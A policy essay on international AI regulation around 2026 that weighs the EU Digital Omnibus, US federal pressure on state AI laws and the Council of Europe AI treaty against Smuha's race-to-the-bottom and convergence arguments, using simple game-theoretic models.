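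The American tariff threats of summer 2026 did not concern the AI Act either. In June, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies' digital services (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, members of Congress asked for a trade investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two EU laws on online platforms (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump threatened new tariffs over a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act (Campbell 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

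The July threats came after the Council had adopted the Omnibus, so they can't have caused it. The fine on Google suggests that the EU does not give way on every technology law. American pressure may have strengthened the case for the Omnibus, but Europe's worries about competitiveness would probably have led to some delay anyway.

### American moves against state laws

American states have not competed to offer the weakest AI rules. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. The federal government, however, has tried to remove their rules. Abiri recounts that the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing the AI race to China. The moratorium did not become law.

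Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later federal efforts to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state law.

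xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, though the timing alone does not prove it.

By 29 November 2026 Congress had not passed a law to override the states' AI rules. The proposals before it would also add federal protection:

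- Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.
- A Senate draft from September, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on, would override state AI laws. In return, AI companies would owe a duty of care and the government could block unsafe models.
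- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, now wants stronger state laws to survive.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. That version would set a federal minimum, and its override of state laws would not lower protection. The executive's approach could lower protection, because a court victory against a state law would remove the law without replacing it.

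### Smuha's definition applied

A race to the bottom, as Smuha describes it, requires both a competitive motive and people left unprotected. The Omnibus fits the first condition, since Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council when it was adopted, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Whether it leaves people unprotected is disputed.

EDRi calls the EU "a champion in a race to the bottom". Job applicants and borrowers assessed by high-risk systems must wait 16 more months for the Act's safeguards, and workers who use AI-controlled machines depend on rules the Commission has not yet written. But ECNL, one of the groups behind EDRi's paper, acknowledges in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that legislators rejected some of the most dangerous changes.

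On the other side, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, found that the proposal left the Act's risk levels and substantive duties alone. The final law went further by exempting machinery, but most of the high-risk duties remain, with fixed dates. The Act's earlier bans still apply, as does the GDPR. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

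Smuha's definitions can't settle this dispute, because EDRi and Raposo disagree about how much protection is "appropriate". A critic who thinks the Act overregulates could describe cutting its duties as a step towards the top.

On the evidence so far, the EU has lowered protection for competitive reasons, but people are still far from unprotected. This still counts against Smuha's optimism. European governments acted as if the trust premium were too small to justify the cost of the high-risk duties, before those duties could build any trust. They may soon reopen the question, since the Commission plans a wider "digital fitness check" of EU technology law for early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. If the EU then drops the high-risk duties or postpones them again, EDRi's description will be much harder to dismiss.

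## Common rules, competing rules, or a mix of both

States that fear losing business to laxer rivals can agree on common rules. In 2021, Smuha saw such agreements forming alongside the national race. In May 2019, OECD members and six partner countries adopted principles for AI that rely heavily on the European expert group's idea of trustworthy AI. The European Commission had sat on the OECD's drafting group. A month later the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles that drew on the OECD's. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published a draft recommendation on AI ethics in September 2020. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, set up a committee in September 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI. It was then the only international organisation besides the EU to have announced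 that it would consider binding rules.

Smuha says that governments also compete inside these organisations. She calls them "battlegrounds", where each power wants its own standard to become the global one because its companies have already adapted to it. When ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, created a joint sub-committee on AI, China and the United States fought over its leadership. Governments also seem to compete through the IEEE, an engineers' association driven mainly by industry, and the ITU, a UN telecommunications agency driven mainly by states.

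States that agree on a common technical standard have a reason to keep to it. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that state A gets 3 and state B gets 2 if both use A's standard, that the figures are reversed if both use B's, and that each gets 1 if they use different ones. They will argue over which to choose, but once they settle on A's, B would drop from 2 to 1 by leaving. If they agree instead on a level of protection, each may gain by quietly undercutting the other. Common technical standards can therefore last without sanctions, while common protection may need them.

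### Two tests for a common rule

Smuha gives two reasons to welcome convergence. People would have basic safeguards wherever they live, and no country could gain an advantage by dropping protections that others keep. But she asks how high the common level of protection is and how stable it is.

The level of protection that common rules set matters because countries with different values may settle for whatever the least protective of them can accept. Smuha wants a level that secures fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that leaves each country free to go further at home. For stability, she prefers binding, effectively enforced rules to voluntary guidelines, though she concedes that states can breach even the firmest agreement, especially in military matters.

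In the two-state game from the previous section, a state that was lax while its rival protected people got 4 instead of 3. If a treaty imposes a penalty $s$ on any lax state, that state gets $4 - s$ against a protective rival and $2 - s$ against a lax one, while a protective state still gets 3 and 1. Protecting people is then better in both cases if $s > 1$. If only a share $q$ of breaches is penalized, the condition becomes $qs > 1$. A penalty of 4 imposed on one breach in five averages 0.8 per breach, which is too low to deter either state.

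States that deal with each other year after year may not need a formal penalty. Suppose each state protects people as long as the other does, and both become permanently lax after a breach. The state that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, since it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous year's, the later losses add up to $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 1 when $\delta > 1/2$. Governments that care enough about the future would then keep the agreement. But they must be able to see each other's breaches, and carrying out the threat to become lax would leave people in both countries unprotected.

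The two tests can also pull against each other. A government that expects real penalties has a reason to promise less.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's work led to the Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the technology. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had not entered into force by late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

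The treaty takes effect more than three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from member states of the Council of Europe. Of the two ratifications so far, only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards those three, because the EU is not a member state. If the remaining three ratifications all came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

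Its level of protection is hard to determine. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research and development. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the civil society group ECNL, called its principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

Each party also chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take other measures that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies by implementing the AI Act, which EU Monitor describes as the main EU law for carrying out the treaty. The treaty therefore probably adds little to what European companies already have to do. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk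 AI systems, the EU will also be late in delivering much of what it promised under the treaty.

The treaty does worse on stability. Each party must have an independent oversight mechanism, and a Conference of the Parties will follow up on implementation. But Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports complaints that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms, so in the game's terms, $s$ is little more than embarrassment. The EU is also unlikely to press others on the largest exemption, because a Council of the European Union document says the Commission should take no position on national security at the conference.

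The negotiations fit Smuha's picture of a battleground. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) recounts that EU governments authorised the Commission in November 2022 to negotiate for the Union. Under draft instructions, the Commission was to seek a risk-based treaty fully compatible with the AI Act. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen exaggerated when she wrote, after the first signatures, that "Europe's AI Act is going global" (Agence Europe, *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*). The published draft of December 2023 set principles for all the AI systems it covered, whereas the Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models.

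### The Paris statement

China did join a looser text, a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that governments issued at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Ben Crum writes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that every EU member state supported it alongside China, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The statement echoes many of the AI Act's concerns, but it is a declaration without sanctions, so a government that ignores it risks only criticism.

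Both refusals came from countries that had signed the Framework Convention five months earlier. The United States had a new president by then, which bears out Smuha's warning that the stability of common rules depends on political stability. The same British government signed the convention and declined the later text, so a change of government doesn't explain its refusal.

### The same mistake everywhere

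Even if common rules were protective and stable, Smuha sees two reasons for caution. The first is that nobody yet knows well how AI will affect people or how regulation will affect AI. The European expert group admitted in 2019 that "little evidence is available to inform policy-making". If every country adopts the same bad rule, the damage is worldwide and harder to undo, and even if the rule is only mediocre, no country is trying a better one that the others could learn from. She adds that the harm from a failed experiment must be tolerable. A town that sets the wrong tax rate can correct it the next year, but correcting a rule on AI does little for a patient whom an AI system has already misdiagnosed.

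Almada and Radu describe a possible example of such a mistake. The EU can harmonise rules for its single market but has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it modelled the AI Act on product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that may crush a hand, but less well for small harms that accumulate. Suppose a job applicant from a minority is 5% less likely than others to pass each of ten automated screenings. The applicant is then about 40% less likely to pass all ten ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), though each screening looks nearly harmless on its own.

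The Act also states its requirements for high-risk systems in abstract terms. Companies have to translate them into software, often using technical standards that private bodies write and the public rarely sees. Almada and Radu doubt that these bodies should decide what protecting a fundamental right means.

Almada and Radu fear that these weaknesses will spread with the Act. Companies and the public may assume that a system which meets EU rules respects people's rights. Most other governments do not share the EU's legal limits, so they could write rights-based laws, but some lack technical expertise and may leave the hard work to the EU. Almada and Radu think the weaknesses are less likely to spread through governments than through companies and the public.

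So far the danger is limited, because few countries have copied the Act closely, and China, Singapore and Colorado offer other models for comparison. The criticism also applies less to the Act's outright bans, which don't depend on a company's own risk calculation. But the argument is a problem for Smuha, who presents the shared mistake as a cost of harmonisation, because this one would spread through markets and imitation, without any treaty. If one power clearly wins the race to AI regulation, the world ends up with a single model, just as it would if governments had negotiated one. Her argument therefore supports keeping several models in use, which competition does not guarantee.

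### Countries with different needs

The other reason for caution is that AI will affect countries differently, so rules designed around rich countries may work badly in poorer ones. Smuha cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that North America and China will gain most in percentage terms, and arguments that poorer economies depend more on jobs that are easy to automate.

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* makes this point much more forcefully and calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American technology policy think tank, published it in January 2026. The paper favors large technology companies, and it repeats Meta's own estimate that the metaverse could add almost 2.5% to Indonesia's GDP.

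Most of its evidence concerns data protection laws modelled on the GDPR, and the strongest part is about enforcement. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% gap in its resources. Egypt passed a law in 2020 but still had no data protection authority in 2022. That year, Cape Verde's regulator approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad and issued no fines. Each of these countries took on the administrative requirements of a European law without the capacity to protect many people with it. In Brazil, the new rules benefited foreign suppliers. The number of Western companies selling privacy technology there rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four domestic companies.

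Other evidence in the paper is much weaker. ITIF cites a study that links data restrictions to a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR applied only from May 2018, so it can hardly have caused the fall.

The paper also cites a study that supports a reply. In it, digital trade rose by up to 14% for countries whose data protection the EU recognised as adequate. Copying EU rules can evidently increase trade if the EU grants recognition, though ITIF fairly complains that the EU has recognised few poorer countries. The reply doesn't apply to AI, because the AI Act offers no such recognition.

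Smuha cites research suggesting that low- and middle-income countries could be more vulnerable to AI's social harms. If so, they may need stricter rules in some areas. A country with a weak regulator has good reason to avoid imposing long documentation requirements, but it could still ban a few practices outright. ITIF wants poorer countries to shape AI rules with their neighbours, which would be convergence on a smaller scale.

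### Where common rules belong

Smuha concludes that governments should combine common and competing rules, and adopts the term "regulatory co-opetition" from the legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin. States would agree on a common base and compete through the rules they add to it. The base might even improve the competition, because national rules are easier to compare when they share a framework. She suggests that states harmonise their rules where unregulated AI in one state would hurt people in another. They can more safely leave other matters to national competition.

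The criterion works well for a bank that uses AI to score local borrowers. The people the bank wrongly rejects live in the country, and their government can set rules for any lender that serves them. If one country requires a human to review every refusal and another requires only an explanation, both can learn from the results.

The case for common rules is clear for AI that breaks into computer networks, since the victims are often abroad. But governments want such tools for their own security, and the Framework Convention exempts national security. The criterion therefore favours common rules in a field where states are especially unwilling to accept them.

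The criterion doesn't clearly favor national or common rules for police use of face recognition. The harm falls mostly on people inside the country, which suggests national rules. But their government may be causing the harm, so they can't rely on it for protection. People in that position most need the basic safeguards that were Smuha's first reason for convergence.

Undercutting is also a problem for the cross-border harm criterion. If investment lost to states with weaker rules counts as cross-border harm, nearly every expensive rule qualifies for harmonisation, including rules on credit scoring. If it doesn't count, the criterion doesn't cover Smuha's second reason for convergence, which was to stop states from profiting by dropping protections.

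### Learning from rivals or splitting into blocs

Crum thinks "race" is the wrong word for what regulators do. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", which describes governments that face a common problem, don't know what works and have no central authority above them. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. Their rules become similar where a measure proves effective, though differences remain where circumstances differ.

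Crum's main evidence is the design of the AI Act, which leaves much to be decided later. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. He thinks either arrangement may come to dominate. Ideas from abroad can also enter EU rules through the European standards bodies.

An open-ended law leaves room for governments to learn, but doesn't show that they have. Better evidence would be a government changing a rule after seeing its results elsewhere, which did not happen with the Digital Omnibus. Crum also concedes that political conditions have become less favorable to cooperation. The Trump administration has sided with American technology companies against EU rules, and China seems less interested in working with others since the success of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek.

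Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects states and companies to face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Arbitrage means companies exploit the differences between countries' rules, for instance by moving to a country with laxer rules. Fragmentation means each country insists on its own rules, so companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Clubs of countries with similar interests could reduce both problems by harmonising their rules, but Lancieri also sees the high stakes pushing countries towards isolation.

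In a summary of this research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government then enforces harder or tolerates the evasion, and companies can finally leave the market. When many countries are involved, Lancieri et al. expect "strategic fragmentation", in which states guard their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where the benefit is clear. They also warn that companies may persuade governments to harmonise on lax rules, which would be convergence at too low a level to meet Smuha's test.

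Crum expects a state to adopt rules that have worked elsewhere, while Lancieri and colleagues expect it to adopt those of its partners. The Framework Convention looks rather like a club, since its signatories outside Europe include Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. The Paris statement does not, because the EU and China signed it but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vietnam's AI law fits Crum's account better, as Vietnam borrowed from the EU without joining any European bloc. But it did so before the EU's own high-risk duties had taken effect, when nobody had yet seen the design work.
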